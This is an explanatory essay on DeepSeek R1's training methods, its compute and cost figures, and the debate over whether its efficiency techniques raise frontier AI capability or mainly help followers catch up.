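# Whether the efficiency techniques of DeepSeek R1 can be scaled up to build more capable frontier models

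## What DeepSeek R1 was and why it cost little to train

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On several mathematics and programming tests, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced in 2024. DeepSeek reported using only a few million dollars' worth of computing time to train it. The company also published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, for anyone to download. Investors around the world sold technology shares that January because they worried that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading AI companies, CTV News reported later that year.

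R1 raised the question of whether its methods only make good models cheaper to build or also make the best models better when a developer uses more computing power. Answering it first requires knowing what the methods are and how much they saved.

### How developers train a reasoning model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

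All later training is called post-training. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. For years, developers have made better models largely by using more compute, so frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date, have usually been expensive to train. A better method can reach the same level of performance with less compute, and the factor by which it reduces the compute needed is called its compute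 multiplier.

### A base model with reinforcement learning added

DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion of which are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1 has the same architecture and size. DeepSeek described the added training in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in Nature that September.

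The team began with an experiment named R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model without first showing it worked examples. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored each answer by checking its final result against the known solution or, for code, by running it against test cases. The algorithm then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the 16. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers had also grown much longer and were hard to read, sometimes mixing Chinese and English in one chain of reasoning.

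To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and ran a new round of reinforcement learning. The team then collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the resulting model, added about 200,000 samples from other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. Finally, they ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

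This recipe depends heavily on the model it starts from. If a model almost never reaches a right answer, all 16 attempts will usually score zero, leaving the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, argued in the days after the release that having a base model as good, cheap and fast as V3 was most of the difficulty. Guo and colleagues interpret their own result similarly, saying that the base model already had the potential for complex reasoning and the training drew it out.

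The launch scores show how much ability R1's training drew out. DeepSeek published results for R1 and o1 on the ten benchmarks below. The V3 column gives scores for the finished chat model, which had gone through its own post-training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems (%) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
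| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems (%) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge (%) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
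| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 leads on five benchmarks and o1 on five. (Epoch AI counted six of eleven for o1 because it included Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile.) Most of the margins are small. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily access the model from mainland China. Epoch expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since laboratories tend to publish the benchmarks on which their own models look good.

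R1's gains over V3 are uneven. Reinforcement learning doubled the AIME score but added only about five points on factual questions, where o1 kept a lead of 17 points. It added only seven points on software repair, which DeepSeek attributed to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking each attempt takes so long. Ordinary users saw little difference between R1 and o1. On January 24, 2025, the two shared first place with a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Newer models have since far surpassed both.

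### Where the methods came from

Most of the techniques that people associate with R1 are older than R1, and several are older than DeepSeek.

| Method | What it does | First appeared | DeepSeek's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Sends each token through a few of many sub-networks | 2017, for large language networks | Own variant in 2024, then V2 and V3 |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Keeps a short compressed record of each earlier token | May 2024 | Introduced with DeepSeek-V2 |
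| FP8 training | Does much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | 2018 | V3, December 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict further ahead than the next token | April 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) | Scores each answer against others to the same question | February 2024 | DeepSeekMath; with program-checked rewards at large scale in R1, January 2025 |
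| Distillation | Trains one model on the outputs of another | 2015 | V3's post-training and R1's smaller versions |

The V3 report credits outside work for the general idea of experts and for low-precision training. It claims more specific advances as new, including the demonstration that FP8 works on an extremely large model and a way of spreading tokens evenly over the experts that mostly avoids the usual penalty term in training. *DeepSeek-R1* credits GRPO and multi-token prediction to papers from 2024. Its new contribution in January 2025 was to demonstrate that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, applied to a strong base model without worked examples, produces long and effective reasoning. Before R1's release, DeepSeek had already distilled some reasoning from an unreleased R1-series model into V3, so the V3 scores in the table partly reflect R1.

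The methods save different things, and a count of FLOP captures only some of the savings. Mixture of experts lowers the count by using fewer parameters for each token. FP8 leaves the count unchanged but makes each operation faster and reduces memory use. MLA uses somewhat more arithmetic to save memory when the model generates text, so it matters to training mainly in the reinforcement learning stage, where the model generates millions of answers. GRPO removes the second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that the older algorithm PPO trains alongside the model to score unfinished answers. Multi-token prediction mostly produces a better model from the same data. Because each saving can grow or shrink for different reasons, a developer who adopts all of these methods at ten times the scale should not expect one common multiplier to carry over.

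### How much computation V3 and R1 took

For pretraining there is a standard approximation. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is then six times the active parameters times the number of tokens. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

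If the model had used all its experts, and so all 671 billion parameters, for every token, the same formula gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the run, eighteen times as much. The compute multiplier from using only some of the experts is smaller than eighteen, because a model that used them all would probably also have been better.

DeepSeek's reported costs can be checked independently against its hardware. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Epoch AI calculated that the chips needed to run at only 23% of their peak speed to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. That rate is low, and Epoch remarked that it was more puzzling that the run had cost so much. The likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts model has to send data between chips during training. Epoch found no sign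 that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

Comparisons with other models are much less certain. In a note to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including post-training, and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. If both figures are right, R1 matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. But OpenAI has never published o1's size or training data. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the added training took little compute by comparison.

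Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores. It fitted curves to models of known compute and used them to estimate the compute that matched GPT-4o's results. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates the compute used by efficiently trained models, so if OpenAI had private methods as good as DeepSeek's, GPT-4o took less compute than estimated and the tenfold gap is smaller. Epoch's database labels o1's compute "speculative", which means the estimate could be out by a factor of 30 either way. Epoch still thinks it likely that o1 took more than 10^25 FLOP, given OpenAI's computing resources.

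Meta's Llama models allow a firmer comparison because Meta disclosed their size and data. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times V3's pretraining compute, and DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model of the time. The smaller Llama 3-70B took about twice V3's compute and, as Epoch notes, did significantly worse. So V3 needed far less compute than some well-funded competitors' models. These numbers don't show whether V3 was also more efficient than the closed laboratories' models, or by how much. They also don't show how much of V3's efficiency came from DeepSeek's methods and how much from its choice of training data, about which outsiders know much less.

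### The two cost figures

Two dollar amounts have circulated since 2025, about $5.6 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. DeepSeek calculated both by multiplying the hours its H800 chips spent on the training stages it named by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The V3 figure is in the V3 report, and the R1 figure is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* but was not in the January 2025 preprint.

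| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

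The arithmetic is correct. R1-Zero, for example, ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The $294,000 covers only the cost of turning V3 into R1, though it is often mistaken for the full cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together the stages cost about $5.9 million, of which R1's own share is 5%. Most of what made R1 cheap was therefore already in V3.

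The published hours also show that an earlier estimate was too high. In January 2025 Epoch AI put the first round of reinforcement learning at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and about $1 million, which it later described as some 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. The estimate assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and Epoch flagged this as its largest uncertainty. The real steps were 128 times smaller. The cost was only about five times smaller, so the answers must have been longer than Epoch assumed, or the chips must have run far less efficiently than in pretraining, and probably both. Even at pretraining efficiency, R1's 147,000 hours would amount to less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That puts R1's total nearer to 3.5 × 10^24 than to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about o1. More importantly, reinforcement learning for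 R1-Zero took under 4% of the chip-hours of V3's pretraining, which left a great deal of room to increase it.

Neither figure covers the full cost of developing the model. V3's main run wasted little computation, since DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but DeepSeek states in the V3 report that the total excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which it compared architectures, algorithms and data. For R1, the team first tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and the table of costs leaves those tests out. The 5,000 hours listed for V3's post-training also cannot include the training of the R1-series model that served as V3's teacher.

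The rent of $2 an hour also replaces the cost of buying the chips, which a company has to pay even when they are idle. The $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out salaries too. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior researcher at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the Nature paper has well over a hundred authors. A hundred people at the bottom of that range would cost $10 million a year, nearly twice the figure for V3. These omissions may explain why the outside estimates for V3 reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The whole project could have cost that much even if $5.6 million is right for the final run.

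CTV News compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The ratio between the two figures means very little, because the $294,000 covers a short stage of post-training, while Altman's figure covers at least whole base models and perhaps research too. Price comparisons are also misleading. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

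The gap is still wide when only final training runs are compared. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give 86 million chip-hours, more than thirty times what V3's pretraining took. DeepSeek had not yet used its methods in a run close to that size.

Research compute is the missing item that matters most to whether the methods can raise the frontier. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that the final run is the smaller part of the spending at the companies whose accounts allow a comparison, which are OpenAI and two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek has published no such accounts, but it presumably also had to try many ideas to find the few that worked. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements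 for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that took significant resources, the requirement has doubled every year. Cheap final runs may therefore depend on increasingly expensive experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them.

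## Three answers: a higher frontier, less need for compute, or faster catching up

A developer that learns to train the same model for less can keep the money or spend it on a better model. In the weeks after R1's release, people who had read the same technical reports disagreed about which the industry would do and who would gain. Their answers fall into three views. On the reinvestment view, developers put the savings into larger efforts, and the best models improve. On the sufficiency view, developers no longer need very large compute budgets to build the most capable models. On the catch-up view, the methods help followers get closer to the frontier but not move past it.

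### The reinvestment view

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest early statement of the reinvestment view in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He starts from the observation that performance rises smoothly with training compute. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A compute multiplier of 2 halves the cost of reaching each score, so 40% costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, many of them around 1.2, some around 2 and occasionally one around 10.

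Amodei argues that a company that could now reach 60% for half the price will usually still spend the full $100 million or more. On his curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so doubling the effective budget would lift the $100 million model from 60% to about 66%. That is a modest gain, but he thinks another factor of ten can separate an undergraduate's skill from a doctoral student's, and that buyers value the difference so highly that the savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models". He expected American and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's innovations to training runs that would still cost billions of dollars but produce better models than the companies had planned.

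Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already given names to the two things that happen when training gets more efficient. They write performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the investment needed for a given performance, which they call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given investment buys, which they call the performance effect. In Amodei's example, the access effect is the fall from $100 million to $50 million and the performance effect is the rise from 60% to 66%.

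The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest investors can still stay ahead. Suppose a new capability appears above a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the largest investor reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, then an individual. By the time the others reach that level, the largest investor has reached a higher one. Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone gets the improvements and that performance has no ceiling.

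The first assumption may understate the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, so OpenAI's researchers can read how it built V3, while DeepSeek has to guess at much of what OpenAI does.

Other writers applied the same reasoning to R1. An article in Just Security used the performance effect to argue that DeepSeek's advances make compute more important, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply them to far larger clusters of chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's own chief executive had called access to computing power the company's main obstacle. This is good evidence that the people who knew the methods best expected to do more with more chips, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because a company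 also needs chips to run experiments and serve users, and DeepSeek's app had just gained millions of users.

Amodei also denied that V3 was a break with the past. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and he put V3 a factor of two behind the leading American models of the year before. By those estimates, a model that comes a year later and is a factor of two worse should cost about an eighth as much. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits that range. But two of the inputs are guesses, and the third is a cost whose exact figure Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, has not published.

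Amodei thought R1 was less interesting than V3 as engineering. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model for a while, if they had a strong base model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

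Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar cycle from experience in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*. Each time OpenAI reached a new level of performance by scaling up, other companies matched it within a few years at most and typically within months. They usually spent much less, because they could build on research published in the meantime. The companies with the most computing power then benefited from the same savings in their next training run. As evidence, Brundage cites cuts of more than 90% in the prices OpenAI charged developers. Those cuts show that the savings reached OpenAI, but not that it used them to raise the frontier, since a company that simply sold the same quality for less would also have cut its prices.

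The reinvestment view therefore holds only if better methods work in large training runs and the extra capability is worth more to the developer than the money saved. Amodei treats the economic condition as obvious, but he has a stake in it because he heads a company that raises money to train large models. He also wrote his essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China.

### The sufficiency view

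Many investors drew the opposite conclusion. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, which *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) called the largest one-day loss of any company in history. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, recorded falls that day of more than 19% at the chip company Broadcom, more than 15% at the chipmaker TSMC and about 15% at Oracle, a main investor in a planned $500 billion data-centre project. Shares in two electricity companies also fell, Constellation's by 20% and Vistra's by more than a quarter. Both had been among the best performers of 2024 because investors expected data centres to need a lot of power. The sellers evidently thought that better methods would reduce demand for chips and electricity.

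Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger and former investment analyst, had made that argument three days earlier. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, he published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia on January 24, and two well-known investors shared it with their millions of followers. The Felder Report quotes Emanuel's central claim, that DeepSeek had matched comparable models at about 1/45 of the compute cost and that the industry had been "massively over-provisioning compute resources".

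The factor of 45 is hard to support, given that V3's saving over Llama 3.1-405B was a factor of about eleven. Even if it were correct, it would not by itself mean that the industry had bought too many chips. If the compute needed for each unit of work falls to a fifth, total demand for compute falls only if the amount of work grows less than fivefold. Fortune (2025) argued on the day of the crash that cheaper AI could raise demand for advanced chips. Nvidia responded by praising R1 as an example of "Test Time Scaling", which means using more computation while answering to get better answers. A reasoning model can need more chips to run than an ordinary model, even if it needed few to train.

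Nvidia's later share price doesn't settle the matter either. Two weeks after the crash, the shares were still more than 11% below their January record, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shares no longer bulletproof as DeepSeek fears linger* (2025). Fortune reported that Nvidia later became the first company to reach a valuation of $5 trillion, which went badly for anyone who had bet on falling demand for chips. But a share price reflects how many chips investors expect companies to buy, and companies can buy chips to serve more users, or buy too many. Only the performance of the models can show whether top capability requires those chips.

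Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, defended the sufficiency view in *IBM CEO* (2025), an opinion piece for Fortune. He wrote that DeepSeek had disproved the assumption that cutting-edge models need more than $1 billion and thousands of the latest chips. He compared AI with early computing, in which storage and processing were prohibitively expensive until engineering brought the cost down. "There is no law of physics that dictates AI must remain expensive", he wrote, and he rejected the idea that the future of AI depends on data centres the size of Manhattan. As evidence, he said that purpose-built models had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times in IBM's own work.

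That evidence concerns particular business tasks, and IBM sells small models for such tasks. Krishna was more careful in *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, an interview from the same month published by Perrigo. He expected a few very large models costing a couple of billion dollars or more to train, alongside thousands of small ones that would use the large ones as teachers. IBM had chosen small models, he said, because a model with a trillion parameters costs 10,000 times as much to run as one with 10 billion, and few businesses would pay that for an answer that is 1% better.

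Krishna's calculation assumes that running costs rise with the square of a model's size. But the computation per token rises only in proportion to the active parameters, so the larger model should need about 100 times as much as the smaller one, and less if it is a mixture of experts. The square is roughly right for training if the developer increases the data in step with the parameters. His point still holds for a business that would gain only 1%, but it would not apply to someone who needs a model for a task that no small model can do.

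### Diminishing returns, and how to measure them

A more general argument that extra compute buys little comes from three researchers at MIT, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a developer whose budget never grows, which they call meek, with one whose budget grows exponentially. Their measure is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They take its relation to training compute C from earlier experiments:

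L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as compute grows, but halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The researchers treat this as a leading budget for 2017. Each year, a dollar buys both developers 1.4 times as much computation because hardware improves, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The growing developer also multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

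| Years from start | Growing developer's budget | Fixed developer's loss above the floor | Growing developer's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 8 | $26 million | 0.156 | 0.032 | 0.124 | 4.8 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 10.7 |

The difference in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the gap between the two developers' budgets keeps widening. By the twelfth year, the developer with the growing budget spends over four million times as much as the other for a lead of 0.061. If loss is what matters, the extra money buys very little by then, as the sufficiency view requires. The developer with the fixed budget gets this close only because hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone, so the argument depends partly on published methods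 such as DeepSeek's.

In the last column, however, the same two developers start level but move apart. After 3.3 years the fixed developer's avoidable loss is about twice the other's, and by the twelfth year it is more than ten times as large. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes the same three researchers, proves that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, it eventually closes. On a measure without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

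Task length shows why this matters in practice. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, and that the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, independently of the others. The longest task that it completes with probability q is then approximately

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

If steps fail independently, a model that fails at one step in 100 has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that fails at one step in 1,000 has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Someone who checks every step may not pay extra to go from 99% to 99.9% reliability, but the improvement matters more to someone who wants to hand over a long job, because the better model can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. This calculation is a simplification, since real steps are not independent and a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. Even so, the sufficiency view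 looks much stronger for short tasks with a clear maximum score than for long ones.

There is little direct evidence of convergence. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the test has a maximum score, so their later theorem implies that the gap had to close eventually. When they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or widen, but the results were inconclusive.

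They also doubt that their formula applies to the training that made R1 a reasoning model. The formula describes how well a model learns a fixed body of human text, whereas reinforcement learning and training on generated data change what the model learns. The convergence could also take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues stress that the leaders can pull further ahead before the gap begins to close, even on measures where it must eventually close.

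### The catch-up view

On the catch-up view, R1 was cheap largely because OpenAI had gone first. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written in the days after the release, collected several versions of this argument. At a closed-door meeting held by a Chinese venture capital firm on January 26, 2025, a participant estimated that followers needed only a tenth of the compute, and added that explorers still have to train many models to find the next advance. Sam Altman had written that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thought OpenAI had done most of the hard work by showing other teams that reinforcement learning on a language model works and roughly which direction to take.

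The record of the same meeting contains a more technical reason to doubt that efficient methods raise the frontier. A company with few chips must put efficiency first, while a large company wants the best model as soon as possible. Methods that save computation on a cluster of 2,000 chips may not work well on one of 10,000, where keeping the whole system stable matters more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the 2,000-chip case is a fair description of its position.

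Knowing that something works helps, but it doesn't replace the skill needed to build it. DeepSeek released a reasoning model before Meta and xAI did, though both had more chips and strong reasons to want one. Second Thoughts found no single explanation and suggested a combination, including a strong, focused team at DeepSeek and less urgency at the large laboratories.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI examined the view more systematically. It considered whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier by using their compute more efficiently. For each of three ways they might do so, it assessed whether the gain would help the laboratory with less compute much more than the one with more. A gain that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

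The most ambitious way is to invent better methods faster than the leaders, and it is the only one of the three that could take a follower directly past them. Scarce compute may help a small laboratory do this, because it has a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute and loses less when an experiment fails than a company whose runs cost many times as much. DeepSeek has already produced important ideas, including MLA and GRPO. But Epoch AI notes that testing an idea at scale takes compute, that some innovations save more in larger runs, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice DeepSeek's rates after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also produced the scaling laws, reasoning models, and modern language models built on the Transformer network design. The essay concludes that invention probably favours the richer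 side.

Followers can also copy the leaders' methods, sometimes quickly even when little is public. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep working during that time. The leaders can also copy followers, especially a company that publishes as much as DeepSeek. Epoch doubts that copying helps followers enough to offset a tenfold gap.

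The third way is to train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch finds this the most promising, because the follower benefits from what the leader has already spent, and guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Epoch concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier. It allows for exceptions after a large breakthrough, as with reasoning models, and describes its evidence as limited.

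### One multiplier, two laboratories

A small example shows how the same discovery can support any of the three views. Lab A has ten units of compute and lab B has one. Multiplying each lab's compute by its compute multiplier gives its effective compute, meaning the amount it would have needed with the old methods to do equally well. The ratio between the labs is then

10 × (A's multiplier ÷ B's multiplier).

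| Who has the new method | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both, with a multiplier of 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Only A | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Both, with a multiplier that grows with scale (8 for A, 5 for B) | 80 | 5 | 16 |
| Both, with a multiplier that shrinks with scale (2 for A, 5 for B) | 20 | 5 | 4 |

If both labs have the method, A can train a model worth 50 units, up from a previous maximum of 10, and B still trails by a factor of ten. This is the reinvestment view. If only B has the method, A still leads, but by a factor of two. To pass A without more chips, B would need a multiplier more than ten times A's.

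Multiplying both labs' effective compute by the same factor leaves the ratio between them unchanged but shrinks the difference in their loss. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use, five times the effective compute cuts each lab's avoidable loss, and therefore the difference between them, by about 22%. Supporters of the sufficiency view can correctly point to the smaller difference, and supporters of the reinvestment view to the unchanged ratio.

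The table also shows why outsiders found R1 hard to interpret. Suppose DeepSeek is B. If A had nothing comparable, DeepSeek's discovery cut the ratio from 10 to 2, and publishing it let A move from 10 units to 50, which raised the frontier. If A had already found an equivalent method and kept it secret, DeepSeek's discovery brought the ratio from 50 back to 10, and publishing it gave A nothing new. In both cases the public sees a small laboratory suddenly come close to a large one, but DeepSeek's methods improve the best models only in the first.

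Amodei expected DeepSeek's innovations to spread to American laboratories "to the extent that" they hadn't already discovered them, which leaves open whether they had. He also praised as innovative DeepSeek's extension of mixture of experts and its handling of the KV cache, the stored data on earlier tokens that a model rereads for each new one. Second Thoughts took that praise as a hint that the large laboratories did not yet have the same advances. The praise is weak evidence of this, since Amodei could speak for one laboratory at most.

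### Where the views agree and where they part

The three views have more in common than the argument of January 2025 suggested. Nobody in that argument disputes the access effect, which is that a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. The parties also assume about the same rate. Amodei guessed a factor of four a year, apparently including hardware, and the hardware and algorithm rates that Gundlach and colleagues use multiply to 3.9.

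The reinvestment and catch-up views are mostly compatible, because a leader can raise the frontier while followers stay a fixed number of months behind it. Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older, as a follower catching up would be. Brundage expected the companies with the most compute to benefit from followers' savings, but he also thought no country could keep a monopoly, since even second place would bring China great military and economic power.

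Krishna's version of the sufficiency view is also compatible with the others, as long as it concerns everyday business tasks. His small models learn from large ones, so someone still has to pay for the large ones. He also did not expect cheaper models to shrink the industry, and predicted in The Edge Malaysia's *IBM CEO says DeepSeek moment will help fuel AI adoption* (2025) that usage "will explode as costs come down". Only the stronger claim, that a modest budget is enough to match the best models of the day, contradicts the reinvestment view outright.

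What remains in dispute comes down to four points that evidence can address.

**Savings at scale.** A developer with ten or a hundred times V3's compute may get a smaller, equal or larger multiplier from DeepSeek's methods. The reinvestment view depends on the savings holding up in large runs. The methods favour followers if the savings shrink with scale, as in the last row of the table above. If the savings grow, developers with the largest budgets gain the most, which would weaken the sufficiency view most.

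**Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek spent so little on R1's reinforcement learning that nobody could tell from it how much a larger budget would improve the results. Amodei expected much larger spending to keep producing better models and to end the brief period in which several companies were level. If the gains instead run out after a few million dollars, a small laboratory can afford nearly all of them, and more near-ties like the one between R1 and o1 are likely.

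**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is a follower's best chance of a gain that the leaders don't share. The catch-up view holds that a student trained this way approaches its teacher and then stalls, so frontier progress still has to come from elsewhere. A student that regularly passed its teacher would undermine that view and make Krishna's few very large models less necessary.

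Once the methods are public, the leaders can combine them with more compute, more experiments and whatever they have kept secret. The reinvestment view implies that the leaders stay ahead because they spend more. The sufficiency view implies that models built on much smaller budgets should match the leaders' models, both on difficult, open-ended work and on tests where both score near the maximum. The catch-up view implies that other developers' lag shortens when the leaders reveal a new idea, but lasts as long as the leaders have more compute.

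## Mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic in larger training runs

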